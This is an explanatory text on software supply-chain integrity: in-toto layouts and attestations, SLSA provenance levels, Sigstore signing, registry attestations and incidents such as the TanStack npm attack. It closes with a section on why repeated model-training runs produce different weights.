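### From reviewed commit to installed program

Each check covers only part of the path from source code to a user's computer. The table follows a Debian package, but uses VCAligner, a Python example, for a check that Debian's services don't fully provide.

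| Link | Check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' intentions to commit | Code review, under controls such as those in SLSA's source track | Reviewers miss a backdoor |
| Commit to release archive | VCAligner, for Python packages with a known repository | Auditors overlook malicious code in an added or altered file |
| Release archive to Debian's copy | orig-check | The official archive is malicious |
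| Maintainer's Git repository to Debian source package | git2dsc | The repository already contains malicious code |
| Source package to binary package | reproduce.debian.net | Both builds use the same backdoored compiler |
| Compiler source to compiler binary | Diverse double-compiling or a bootstrappable build | The compiler's source or the hardware is malicious |
| Binary package to installed program | Signature and digest checks | The publisher signed a malicious package |

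## in-toto and signed records of each build step

The checks described so far cover separate stages, so an attacker can swap a file after one check and before the next. Intruders who broke into the web server of Linux Mint, a Linux distribution, redirected downloads to a modified disk image. The packages inside had signatures, but users' computers didn't verify the image as a whole, and within a couple of hours the attackers controlled about a hundred machines. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019) use this case to argue for in-toto (Latin for "as a whole"), a framework that connects the stages.

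### Layouts and links

The project owner, usually a maintainer, writes and signs a file called a layout, which lists the steps that lead from source code to finished product. For each step, it gives the public keys of those who may perform it, how many of them must do so, and which files may go in and come out. The layout also has an expiry date. In-toto's term for a person or machine that performs a step is "functionary", which covers both a developer approving a release and an automatic build server.

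As a functionary performs a step, a tool writes a record called a link. It contains the command, the digests of the input files ("materials") and output files ("products"), and by-products such as error messages. The functionary signs the link with their key. Users receive the layout and all the links along with the software, and their package manager can check the links against the layout.

In the paper's example, a project owner called Diana divides the making of a small program, foo, into three steps. Suppose Alice tags a revision of the source for release, Bob compiles it, and Clara packs the program together with a translation file. If nobody interferes, their links contain these files (with shortened, partly invented digests):

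| Step | Signed by | Materials | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| tag | Alice | none | foo.c (bff9), foo.po (7d10) |
| build | Bob | foo.c (bff9) | foo (25c6) |
| package | Clara | foo (25c6), foo.po (7d10) | foo.pkg (e4a2) |

### Artifact rules

Diana's layout controls these files with artifact rules, of which there are seven:

| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| CREATE | Accepts a product that was not among the materials |
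| DELETE | Accepts a material that is not among the products |
| MODIFY | Accepts a product that was also a material, if its digest has changed |
| MATCH | Accepts a file if another step's link lists the same file with the same digest |
| ALLOW | Accepts any file with a matching name |
| REQUIRE | Fails if the named file is missing |
| DISALLOW | Fails if any file with a matching name is left |

They work like the rules of a firewall. The verifier puts a step's materials in a queue and applies the rules in order, and each file that a rule accepts leaves the queue. It then does the same with the products. For Clara's materials the layout could have these rules, where the asterisk stands for any name:

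```
MATCH foo WITH PRODUCTS FROM build
MATCH foo.po WITH PRODUCTS FROM tag
DISALLOW *
```

The last line is essential. In the 2019 paper, verification fails as soon as a MATCH rule finds the wrong digest. In version 1.0 of the specification (in-toto, 2023), the rule leaves the file in the queue, and any file still there at the end is allowed by default. Only DISALLOW and REQUIRE can cause a failure. The specification therefore recommends ending every list with DISALLOW *, but its introductory example omits this line and would let a swapped file through under the specification's algorithm.

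### Verification, and what happens to a swapped file

The user's computer performs the checks in this order:

1. Check the layout's signature with the project owner's public key, which the computer must already have.
2. Check that the layout hasn't expired.
3. Load the functionaries' public keys from the layout.
4. For each step, discard any link without a valid signature from an authorized key, and check that enough links remain.
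5. Apply the artifact rules to the materials and products of every step.
6. Run the inspections, which are commands in the layout for the user's computer to run, such as unpacking the product.
7. Apply the artifact rules to the files that the inspections used and produced.

The inspections come after the other checks so that the computer never runs one on a file that no functionary made.

Suppose an attacker breaks into the server where Bob leaves the program for Clara and replaces foo with a backdoored copy whose digest is 9e41. Clara packs the wrong file and signs an accurate link that lists 9e41 among the materials. The first four checks succeed because every signature is genuine. The fifth fails because Bob's link gives 25c6 for foo, so the MATCH rule doesn't accept Clara's copy, which stays in the queue, where DISALLOW * rejects it. An ordinary signature by Clara on foo.pkg would have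 been valid, so checking it would not have revealed the swap.

If the attacker instead replaces foo.pkg after Clara has finished, the last check catches it, as long as the layout includes an inspection that matches foo.pkg with the products of the package step. If somebody skips a step, the fourth check fails because there is no link for that step.

Tampering within a step is harder to catch. If the SolarWinds build server had signed links in 2020, the links would have listed the clean source file and the backdoored library, because the malware swapped the file only while the compiler was running. All the rules would have passed. (SolarWinds now uses in-toto, according to CNCF (2025), the foundation that hosts the project.) Specifying the build command in the layout would not help either. A different command only triggers a warning, because developers often vary the options harmlessly and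 an attacker with a stolen key could forge this field anyway.

### What a stolen key allows

The damage from a stolen key depends on whose it is, as Torres-Arias and Cappos (2019) explain in *in-toto security self-assessment*. A thief with the key for a testing step can fake a successful test. A thief with Bob's key can supply a backdoored foo but can't add files that the rules don't allow. The project owner's key is the most dangerous to lose, because a thief can use it to write a new layout and take over the whole process. Owners rarely need this key, so they can keep it offline.

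An attacker without any keys can still send users an old layout and the old, perhaps vulnerable, software it describes, until that layout expires. To prevent this, in-toto's developers recommend The Update Framework (TUF), a system for distributing signed updates that also protects the owner's public key on its way to users.

in-toto doesn't judge whether a layout is sensible. A project owner can sign one in which nobody reviews the code and an untrusted server builds it, and software made that way will pass.

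### Thresholds and Debian's rebuilders

A project owner can protect an important step by requiring several functionaries to perform it and report the same results. The required number is called the threshold. In one of the specification's examples, two people must each run a program's tests before anyone packages it. For a compiling step, a threshold above one works only if the build is reproducible.

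Debian's experimental prototype, apt-transport-in-toto, extends apt, the program that installs Debian packages. When a user asks for a package, the prototype collects signed links from a list of n rebuilders and lets the installation continue only if at least k of them produced the same file. To install a backdoored package on the user's computer, an attacker would have to corrupt k rebuilders as well as Debian's own build servers.

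Choosing k involves a trade-off, because installation also stops when more than n − k rebuilders are offline or haven't yet built the package. With five rebuilders and a threshold of three, an attacker must control three of them, and installation still works if two are unavailable. A threshold of five would make an attack harder, but one broken server could then block every installation. Ecosyste.ms' *apt-transport-in-toto* contains the prototype's instructions, which describe an option that lets installation continue if the only problem is missing links. The instructions recommend this option only until there are enough rebuilders, which makes sense because an attacker who can block the links could otherwise avoid the check.

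This kind of check isn't in ordinary use. Users have to install the prototype themselves and change their list of package sources, and a copy of its package history shows no new version after September 2024 (Debian, *apt-transport-in-toto*). In November 2025, kpcyrd announced a successor that fetches attestations from rebuilderd servers and lets users set the threshold from a menu (*repro-threshold v0.1.0 released*, 2025). kpcyrd calls it "an experimental attempt" to find out how users would want to declare whom they trust. Debian now packages it, but users still have to turn it on.

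repro-threshold also lets users exempt packages that nobody can reproduce yet, such as the Linux kernel. On the computer in Levsen's example, a strict threshold would have blocked 60 packages. An exemption solves this, but it leaves the kernel, which has full control of the machine, without an independent check.

### The Datadog deployment

Datadog, a company whose software monitors other companies' servers, used in-toto for more than 100 plug-ins that customers install on their own machines. Torres-Arias and colleagues, one of whom worked at Datadog, describe three steps:

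1. A developer tags the source code and signs the link with a key stored on a hardware device.
2. An automatic pipeline packs the code into a Python wheel.
3. A separate stage of the pipeline signs the wheel. Packing can run arbitrary code from the repository, so Datadog keeps the signing keys away from that stage.

The customer's computer then runs an inspection, which unpacks the wheel and checks that the Python and configuration files inside match those the developer signed in the first step. An intruder who controls the whole pipeline therefore can't add code to a plug-in without being noticed. The check is possible because these wheels contain the source files unchanged. If the pipeline compiled the code, the compiled files wouldn't match anything recorded in the first link.

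The in-toto files took up about a fifth of Datadog's package repository in February 2019. The researchers estimated that tracking fewer files and using shorter signatures would reduce this to under 14 percent. For most plug-ins, the records were less than 44 percent of the package's size, but for the worst plug-in they were slightly larger than the package. That plug-in's first link listed 316 files, including tests and icons, of which only 12 went into the wheel. Checking everything added less than 0.6 seconds to an installation on a laptop.

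### Thirty past attacks

The researchers also surveyed 30 attacks and accidents from January 2010 to January 2019, and asked whether in-toto would have prevented each one. They considered three deployments of in-toto: Datadog's, the Debian rebuilders', and the one for the security tool kubesec, which didn't use thresholds.

| Incidents | Datadog | Debian rebuilders | kubesec |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 incidents without a stolen key | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
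| Keydnap, a malicious PyPI package | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| CCleaner, Red Hat | Stopped | Stopped | Missed |
| NotPetya, Operation Red, Kingslayer | Stopped | Missed | Missed |
| Total stopped | 30 (100%) | 27 (90%) | 25 (83%) |

In the CCleaner attack, intruders put a backdoor into a build of a free cleaning tool that users downloaded more than two million times. Requiring a threshold of several builders to agree on the result would have exposed it, and so would Datadog's method, because it doesn't compile anything. In the kubesec deployment, one compromised builder with a valid key is enough for such an attack to succeed. The attackers in the NotPetya group compromised the publishing stage, where Datadog's deployment had a threshold and Debian's didn't. It isn't known whether the NotPetya attackers had stolen a key, so the researchers assumed they had.

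These percentages are probably too high. They come from in-toto's own designers, who assumed that each victim had a well-designed layout and that every user's computer checked it. In seven of the 23 incidents without a stolen key, the attackers had gained access to a code repository. If they had slipped in a change and a developer had tagged the release without noticing, all the links would have been genuine.

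In the later xz attack, a rule that matched the release archive with the tagged source could have exposed the code hidden in the archive. But a malicious maintainer who also controls the layout can write a rule that allows the extra file. The specification assumes that project owners and functionaries are honest.

### From links to a general format

in-toto's format for signed records has spread much further than its layouts. SLSA (2023) published an introduction by in-toto's maintainers, who had met people surprised to learn that the project was more than a file format. in-toto's *Integrations* lists nine organizations or tools, including the code-hosting company GitLab and Tekton Chains, which writes an attestation for every job it observes. The list mentions generating layouts for only one of them, Hoppr.

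in-toto's *Motivating use case* explains why the original files didn't suit large companies. It imagines a company with several hundred computing environments, run by product teams that have no security experts. The security team wants the same rules everywhere, for example that someone has reviewed all the company's own code and that a scan has found no serious vulnerabilities. Having every team write its own layout would be expensive and unsafe. A layout also can't express a rule such as "any number of build steps, as long as each is verifiable." Links have no natural place for the result of a review or scan, so teams would have to force it into a field meant for something else.

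The newer format, called the in-toto Attestation Framework, separates the parts that every record needs from those that depend on its purpose. An attestation that someone has reviewed a commit would have these parts:

| Part | Purpose | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | Holds the statement and the signatures on it | The review system's signature |
| Statement | Links a subject to a claim and identifies the type of claim | "Human review, version 0.1" |
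| Subject | Identifies one or more artifacts by digest | Commit abcdef123456 |
| Predicate | Contains the claim itself, in a form that depends on its type | Passed, with the time and a link to the review |

The envelope and statement have the same format for every attestation, so a program can check the signature and identify the artifact even if it can't interpret the predicate. Predicates exist for test results, lists of a program's components, and traces of what a build did while running. The old link is now one predicate type, and SLSA's build provenance is another. The subject is identified only by a name and a digest, so it can be any file, including a file of model weights.

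The new format probably spread because each participant has less to do. To use a layout, someone has to describe the entire process in advance, collect everyone's keys, and update the file whenever either changes. A build service can sign attestations for all its customers without knowing how they test or publish their software, and one attestation is useful even if the other steps have none.

### Policies and Witness

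Attestations alone don't specify which steps should have happened or who should have performed them. A layout specified both, so users of the newer format need a separate policy. Melara and Kuppusamy (2025), in *Harnessing in-toto Attestations for Security and Compliance with Next-gen Policies*, reported that software buyers and auditors still found it hard to write intuitive rules for the attestations they received. When in-toto reached CNCF's highest maturity level in April 2025, the project still listed better support for policy languages as future work.

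An October 2025 guest post published by SLSA (2025) proposes reviving the layout's rules in a new form. Its example policy covers attestations for a JavaScript package's source, build and release. MATCH rules require the build to start from the verified commit and the release to contain the file that was built. Unlike layouts, the policy can also examine the predicates, for instance to check which service ran the build. The verifier then signs a summary of the result. Users check only this summary, and can reject it if it is more than, say, a day old. The demonstration used synthetic attestations with values from a real package.

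Companies can already use Witness, a free command-line tool that the security company TestifySec built and donated to the in-toto project. In *Witness*, Pogorelec (2026) describes how the tool works. A developer puts `witness run` in front of the usual build command, and the tool signs a record of the materials, command and products. The team also writes and signs a policy that, much like a layout, lists the steps, the types of attestation each one needs and the keys that may sign them. The team can add its own rules in Rego, a general policy language. Before release, `witness verify` checks the attestations against the policy. If anything is missing or wrong, it gives the reason and returns an error that stops an automatic pipeline.

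The software company Autodesk uses Witness with Archivista, a companion program that stores attestations. Jesse Sanford, a software architect there, told CNCF that development teams produce the evidence without any extra work. The signing keys still need careful handling. Witness's tutorial signs the build record and the policy with the same key, and Pogorelec warns that in real use, anyone who stole that one file could forge both the evidence and the rules for judging it.

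## SLSA levels and the verification of provenance

An in-toto attestation can carry any claim about a file, true or false. SLSA build provenance is one of the in-toto predicate types. SLSA grades provenance by how hard it would be to forge, and defines what it must contain and how users should check it. SLSA (2025) announced the current version, 1.2, in November.

### Build levels 0 to 3

Many projects build their releases on a shared service such as GitHub Actions, which runs a project's scripts on GitHub's computers. SLSA divides such a platform into two parts. The operator's control plane accepts requests, sets up a machine for each build and, from level 2 upward, signs the provenance. The build environment is the machine where the customer's scripts run, along with anything they download. SLSA assumes that a customer may be hostile, so level 3 mostly concerns how well the platform protects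 its keys and other customers' builds from the build environment.

| Level | Requirement | What it stops | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Any attack |
| 1 | Provenance exists, though it may be incomplete and unsigned | Mistakes, such as releasing a build of a commit that isn't in the official repository | Anyone can forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Changes to the file or its record after the build | Hostile code that runs during the build can tamper with it |
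| 3 | The platform also isolates builds and keeps its signing keys out of their reach | Tampering during the build by other customers or by people with stolen passwords | An attacker can compromise the platform itself or the source code |

Level 2 is enough to expose a file that someone swapped after the build. SLSA gives the example of Codecov, where an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage that users downloaded from. Provenance would have shown that the file didn't come from the expected build.

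At level 3, a build must not be able to read the signing key, influence another build that is running at the same time, or leave anything behind for the next one. It also must not be able to put false entries in a cache, where builds share files to avoid downloading or compiling them again. These rules would have made the SolarWinds attack harder. If each build had begun on a fresh machine, the attackers couldn't have left their tool on it and would have had to break into the control plane too. Level 3 doesn't protect against an attacker who manages that, or against a dishonest operator.

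Each SLSA level applies to a single build and doesn't cover the libraries that go into it, so a level 3 program can contain level 0 libraries. If the levels did cover libraries, no project could reach a level until all its suppliers had.

### Why no level requires a reproducible build

SLSA's current build track ends at level 3, and reproducible builds appear in SLSA only as a possible requirement of a future level 4. Some descriptions of SLSA nevertheless list them as a requirement of its highest level, probably because the first draft, version 0.1, included them among the requirements of a level called SLSA 4.

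SLSA's reasons for not requiring reproducible builds are mostly practical. Some builds are hard to make reproducible. To have a closed-source program verified by rebuilding, its owner would have to either show the code to outside rebuilders or pay for several independent build systems, as SolarWinds did.

A file can reach SLSA level 3 even if nobody can reproduce it, but rebuilding is still one way to reach a level. A platform can base its signed provenance on a later rebuild that matches the original, and a well-designed group of independent builders can together satisfy all the requirements.

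### A provenance record, field by field

Suppose GitHub Actions builds a package from a repository called octocat/hello-world. The main fields of its provenance would look like this. (The repository, branch and commit come from SLSA's documentation, and the rest is illustrative.)

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| subject | hello.tgz, with a SHA-256 digest beginning 4be1 | Identifies the file that the build produced |
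| buildType | GitHub Actions workflow, version 1 | Identifies the template for running the build and interpreting its parameters |
| externalParameters | Repository octocat/hello-world, branch main | Lists what the customer chose when starting the build |
| resolvedDependencies | Commit 7fd1a60b of that repository | Lists the exact inputs that the build fetched |
| builder.id | GitHub Actions, on GitHub's own machines | Identifies the platform that users have to trust |

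The provenance has separate fields for the branch the customer requested and the commit the platform found there, because a branch such as "main" refers to a different commit each time a developer adds one.

At level 3, the provenance must list every external parameter, so that outsiders have no undeclared way to influence the build. The list of dependencies is "best effort" at every level. If a build script downloads a second script, which downloads a library, the provenance should list both but may omit them. A rebuilder may therefore be unable to repeat a build from its level 3 provenance, which can be less complete than a Debian .buildinfo file.

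The builder identity covers the software, hardware and people that users must trust to run the build honestly. GitHub lets customers run builds on their own machines. A customer's machine may need its own identity, since users who trust GitHub don't necessarily trust the customer.

The platform has to generate or verify nearly every field itself. One exception is the digest of the finished file, which may come from the build environment. This makes little difference, because someone who controls a build can make it output any file.

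### How a verifier checks the record

The verifier is a program that may run on the user's computer or at the package registry. Whoever sets it up first lists the build platforms they trust, the key or identity with which each one signs, and the highest level they will credit it with. A platform may claim level 3 and get credit only for level 2. For each file, the verifier then does the following:

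1. Check the signature on the provenance against the list.
2. Check that the subject's digest matches the file.
3. Check that the record is SLSA provenance and not some other type of attestation.
4. Look up the level for this combination of signer and builder. If the list doesn't include it, assume level 1.
5. Compare the builder, source repository, build type and external parameters with the values expected for this package, and reject any parameter that the verifier doesn't recognize.
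6. Optionally, repeat the process for the dependencies.

The fifth step is easy to neglect, but without it an attack is simple. An attacker copies octocat/hello-world to their own repository, adds a backdoor and has GitHub Actions build it. The first four steps succeed because GitHub did build this file and sign an accurate record. Only the fifth step, which compares the record with expected values, reveals that the code came from the wrong repository.

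The expected values have to come from somewhere. SLSA suggests three sources:

- The verifier can accept the first version of a package and raise an alarm if later provenance differs, which fails if the first version was already malicious.
- The publisher can declare the values, as long as an attacker can't change them alone.
- The package's name can determine them. The programming language Go does this by naming each package after the location of its repository.

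A registry that verifies provenance at upload protects all its users. But if someone later breaks into the registry, only users who verify provenance themselves will notice.

### The source track and verification summaries

Build provenance links a file to a commit, but doesn't show how the commit got into the repository. SLSA 1.2 added a source track for this, with four levels of its own:

| Source level | Requirement |
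|---|---|
| 1 | The code is in a version-control system, so each revision has a fixed identifier |
| 2 | Nobody can rewrite the history, and the hosting system records who made each change, when, and under which rules |
| 3 | The hosting system continuously enforces the organization's own rules, for example that tests must pass |
| 4 | Two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch |

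A project gets credit for a rule only while it enforces that rule. If it requires tests from revision b onward, then turns the requirement off for a week, it can claim continuous testing only from the revision at which it turned the requirement back on. Level 4, which requires two-person review, might have stopped the SushiSwap contractor who redirected cryptocurrency to themselves with a single commit, another of SLSA's examples. But organizations may permanently exempt trusted automated programs from this requirement, so an attacker who controls one could avoid review.

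SLSA treats a release archive as a package, because someone builds it from a commit. An archive that a maintainer assembles on a personal computer therefore can't reach build level 2, however good the repository's controls are. The rule is useful because the xz attacker put a malicious build script in the release archives but not in the repository.

Few users will want to examine records of reviews, tests and builds for every package. They can instead rely on a signed verification summary, though they then depend on the verifier to have checked those records properly. The summary gives the artifact's digest, the policy the verifier applied, the result, and the levels the artifact reached. Hosting systems have to issue one for every revision at source level 1 or above. SLSA's list of permitted values for the summary stops at source level 3, which is probably an oversight.

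### Signing with an identity

Developers have never found signing keys easy to manage. They must keep a key secret for years, give the public half to every user, and replace both if a thief gets hold of the secret half. Sigstore, a free public signing service, avoids most of this by linking signatures to an account or an automated process. Trail of Bits' *We sign code now* (2022) explains the basic method. On GitHub Actions it works roughly as follows:

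1. The build creates a new pair of keys in memory.
2. GitHub gives the build an identity token, a short-lived signed statement naming the repository and the workflow, the file of automated steps that is running.
3. The build sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to the workflow.
4. The build signs the provenance, and Sigstore's transparency log, Rekor, records the signature.
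5. The build discards the secret key.

A user can then check that a particular project's release workflow signed the file, without having to find and trust a key. The log is a public, append-only record, so a project's developers can search it for signatures in their name that they didn't make. The log doesn't prevent false signatures, and it helps to detect them only if somebody checks it.

The method also depends on the company that confirms identities. *DiVerify* (Okafor, Davis and Torres-Arias, 2024) counts this reliance as a vulnerability. Anyone who obtains a valid token can sign as its owner.

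### Attestations on npm, PyPI and GitHub

Debian compiles packages on its own servers, but programming-language registries accept finished files from anyone with an account. A registry can sign these files, but *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that a release uploaded with a stolen access token gets the same signature as a legitimate one. *Securing Packages in npm, Homebrew, PyPI, Maven Central, and RubyGems* (Steindler) reports that several registries are therefore moving from developers' own PGP signatures to attestations about the build.

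Many package registries now also offer trusted publishing. The developer specifies which workflow may publish a package, and the registry accepts that workflow's short-lived identity token instead of a permanent token. Because the short-lived token identifies the workflow that uploaded the file, adding attestations takes little extra work.

npm, the JavaScript registry, has supported provenance since April 2023. At first developers had to request it with an option, but since July 2025 it has been the default for trusted publishing. Each version with provenance has two attestations. One is SLSA provenance, signed through Sigstore, and the other is the registry's own statement that it published the version. npm issues provenance only for builds on cloud machines at GitHub Actions or the similar service GitLab, from a public repository that matches the one listed in the package.

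PyPI made attestations generally available in November 2024, and its standard publishing tool for GitHub Actions now creates them by default for projects that use trusted publishing. These attestations record which trusted publisher uploaded a file, but they aren't SLSA build provenance. Nesbitt found that a recent release of pip, Python's package installer, had only this kind of attestation.

GitHub issues the identity tokens for many of these packages and has its own store of attestations. Projects can reach build level 3 on GitHub only by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own. SLSA (2026) points out that users then have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

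Nesbitt cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA that found complex implementation and unclear communication to be the main obstacles to adoption.

The attestations helped investigators after attackers released malicious versions of the Python package Ultralytics in December 2024. The first versions came from the project's own release workflow and had valid attestations. A later batch had none because the attackers had uploaded it with a leaked token, so investigators could tell the two routes apart.

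### The TanStack attack

On May 11, 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. All had valid provenance. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers released 84 versions in six minutes. The malware stole passwords and other credentials, according to GitLab's advisory database, and each package received two malicious versions. SLSA describes how the attackers got in:

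1. One TanStack workflow ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with the repository's own privileges. The attacker proposed a change containing malicious code, and the workflow ran it.
2. This code put altered files in a cache, under the name that the release workflow would later look up.
3. The release workflow restored the cache and ran the attacker's code. Because this workflow was allowed to request identity tokens, the code could search the memory of the running build, find the token and publish straight to npm.

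The release workflow's test step detected a problem and stopped the run before its normal publishing step, but by then the packages were already on npm.

The provenance was authentic and correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, as well as GitHub's own machines. A verifier following SLSA's steps would have accepted the packages even if it had compared every field with the expected values. The malware went on to infect more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

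Several reports said the packages had level 3 provenance, which would have meant that the highest level had failed. SLSA replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, and that a level 3 platform would have prevented one build from poisoning another's cache. The reply is correct under SLSA's rules, but it doesn't help npm's users much, since they normally get level 2. Also, no build level forbids the unsafe workflow that let the attacker in. An attacker could use the same mistake to steal publishing credentials without tampering with a build.

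Other checks could have caught the attack. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure", so an alarm for packages published from failed runs would have gone off within minutes. Standard SLSA tools don't check a run's final status. Independent rebuilders would not have used the poisoned cache, so they would have found a mismatch if the packages were reproducible. But 84 versions were published in six minutes, so a rebuild would protect users only if their package managers waited for the result before installing.

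In August, attackers published ten malicious versions of another JavaScript package, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised package with valid provenance in September.

In October, researchers disclosed a flaw in npm's trusted publishing. npm had tied the permission to publish to a repository's name instead of its permanent ID, so anyone who claimed an abandoned name on GitHub could publish packages that still listed it as a trusted publisher. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 packages were exposed. Provenance for a package published this way would presumably have named the repository that users expected.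 GitHub says it has fixed the flaw. Permissions that npm hasn't validated now expire after 48 hours.

### Package managers that don't check

Attestations can protect users only if the users' software checks them. In October 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published tests of 25 package managers, the programs that download and install packages. The tests, reported in *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026), were meant to show which package managers would detect that a hacked registry was sending malicious code.

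Ryan ran each package manager in a container with a small sample project and sent its network traffic through a program that inserted malicious code into the packages. The container trusted this program's certificate, so the encrypted connection caused no certificate warnings. Ryan assumed the attacker controlled the registry's public servers but not its secret signing keys. An attack counted as successful if the sample project ran the malicious code.

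Some projects have a lockfile, which records the exact versions of their dependencies and often their digests. Ryan tested the package managers with and without one:

| Does it check the digests of packages? | Package managers |
|---|---|
| Always | Go, vcpkg |
| If the project has a lockfile | Bun, Bundler, Cargo, npm, pnpm, Poetry, SwiftPM, uv, Yarn |
| With a lockfile and extra steps | Conda, Gradle, Pip, NuGet, Pub |
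| No, or not applicable | CocoaPods, Composer, Conan, cpanminus, Gem, Maven, PowerShellGet, PSResourceGet, R |

*Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) argues that a lockfile is weaker protection than it looks, because its digests show whether a file has changed since the developer recorded them, but not whether it was the right file in the first place.

Checking signatures could answer that question, but only Go did so by default. Six others, including npm, could check them after some configuration. Nine had missing or incomplete verification code, and the remaining nine had no signatures to check. The Python package installers pip, Poetry and uv are in the group with missing or incomplete code, so an ordinary installation from PyPI gets no protection from the attestations stored there.

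Go's approach depends partly on reproducibility. A server called the module proxy makes packages from the public repository, so developers don't upload them. A separate database ensures that everyone gets the same file. According to SLSA, people trust the proxy because others can reproduce its packages independently. Unlike in the TanStack case, there is no publishing token for an attacker to steal, but an attacker who can write to the repository could still release malicious code.

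### Kettle, and trusting the chip maker

Build level 3 still requires users to trust the platform's operator. Kettle, the system that Arko and Asad introduced in 2026, runs builds in a trusted execution environment so that users can trust the maker of the processor instead. It uses confidential virtual machines, which run on AMD or Intel processors that encrypt their memory. The operator's software can start such a machine but can't read its memory or change it undetected. A build then goes as follows:

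1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a digest of the firmware, operating system and other software loaded into it. This digest is called the launch measurement.
2. Kettle builds the program inside the machine and writes SLSA provenance, with digests of the source, dependencies, build tools and finished files.
3. Kettle computes the SHA-256 digest of the provenance and passes it to the processor.
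4. The processor signs a report containing this digest and the launch measurement, using a key that the chip maker vouches for.

The user checks the signature on the report, compares the launch measurement with the value published for Kettle, and confirms that the program's digest matches the one in the provenance and the provenance's digest matches the one in the signed report. At least one check fails if the operator swaps the program afterwards, rewrites the provenance to fit the new program, or starts a modified version of Kettle, which changes the launch measurement.

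All this depends on knowing the correct launch measurement. Arko and Asad therefore made Kettle and its virtual machine image reproducible, using StageX, the distribution that is built from a tiny binary seed. A skeptical user can rebuild the image from source and calculate the measurement. The programs that Kettle builds don't have to be reproducible, which also makes TEEs attractive for AI training, where a second run can cost millions.

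Customers can check the launch measurement before sending their source code over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. A company could therefore give outsiders evidence about how it built a closed-source program without showing the code to the cloud provider.

Users still have to trust the firmware and signing keys of AMD or Intel. Kettle can show that a build used a particular commit and particular libraries, but not that these were harmless.

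The TanStack attack suggests another weakness in Kettle. A build can run any code that its scripts download, and Kettle runs that code in the same virtual machine as the program that records the evidence. Malicious code in a build might therefore be able to falsify the provenance before the processor signs its digest. An earlier design by Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues runs the build in a sandbox inside the protected environment, so that it can't interfere with the record. Arko and Asad describe an inner sandbox as a longer-term goal for Kettle.

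SLSA's list of current activities includes draft tracks that address both problems. The build environment track would require hardware that can attest to the state of the build machine, much as Kettle's does. The dependency track would, at its highest level, stop a malicious library from altering the record of how it entered the build.

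## Why repeated training runs produce different weights

Two people who train a model with the same code, data and settings usually get different weights. The main reason is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition, which can change between runs. Several systems published in 2026 can repeat training bit for bit, some only on the same type of hardware and others also on another manufacturer's chips.

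### Rounding and the order of addition

Training mostly uses floating-point numbers, a kind of scientific notation with a limited number of digits. The 32-bit version keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100 million, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. In 32-bit arithmetic, therefore,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

but

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

In the first line, the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000, the nearest number it can represent, so the 1 is lost. In the second line, nothing needs rounding.

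Training consists largely of matrix multiplication, where each number in the result is a sum of many products. In each step, the program runs a batch of examples through the model and calculates the error, known as the loss. It then works backward through the model to find the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights.

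Developers train large models on GPUs, chips that do thousands of calculations at once. To add a long list quickly, a program splits it into parts, adds up each part separately and combines the subtotals. Suppose the list is 100,000,000, 3, 3 and 3:

| Method | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU adds from left to right | Rounding removes each 3 in turn | 100,000,000 |
| Two GPUs add two numbers each | The subtotals are 100,000,000 and 6, and their sum rounds up | 100,000,008 |

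The exact total is 100,000,009. Both results follow the rules of 32-bit arithmetic. In real training, a single sum usually varies only in its last few bits.

### Random seeds and data order

Apart from rounding, runs vary because training usually starts from random weights and reads the data in a shuffled order. A programmer can make both repeatable by fixing the seed for the program's random number generator. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the chip maker's training software, says this adds little overhead and treats bitwise-deterministic training as a separate goal.

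*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same seed gives different random numbers on Apple's GPUs, on NVIDIA's and on an ordinary processor. Even on one GPU, the sequence can depend on how the program divides the work. The paper's solution is to compute the random number at position i directly from the seed and i, so that it doesn't depend on the device or the division of work.

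Data order is a similar problem, because ordinary loading programs form different batches when the number of GPUs changes. Donaghy and colleagues arranged their training text in one fixed stream, cut into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPU 1 reads windows 1, 5, 9 and so on when there are four GPUs, and windows 1, 3, 5 and so on when there are two, but each training step still covers the same set of windows. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a general tool that keeps the overall batches identical in this way.

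When developers fix the seeds and the data order, two runs start with the same numbers and have the same sums to compute. Any remaining difference comes from how those sums are computed.

### What changes the arithmetic

A common but incomplete explanation is that a GPU does many things at once and finishes them in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, tested this with a program that multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. The order changes for reasons more specific than the GPU doing many things at once.

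One cause is atomic addition, an operation that lets many parts of a GPU add to a shared total without overwriting each other's work. The parts add in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces nondeterminism to atomic additions in FlashAttention's backward pass, which computes gradients. FlashAttention is a widely used program for attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another.

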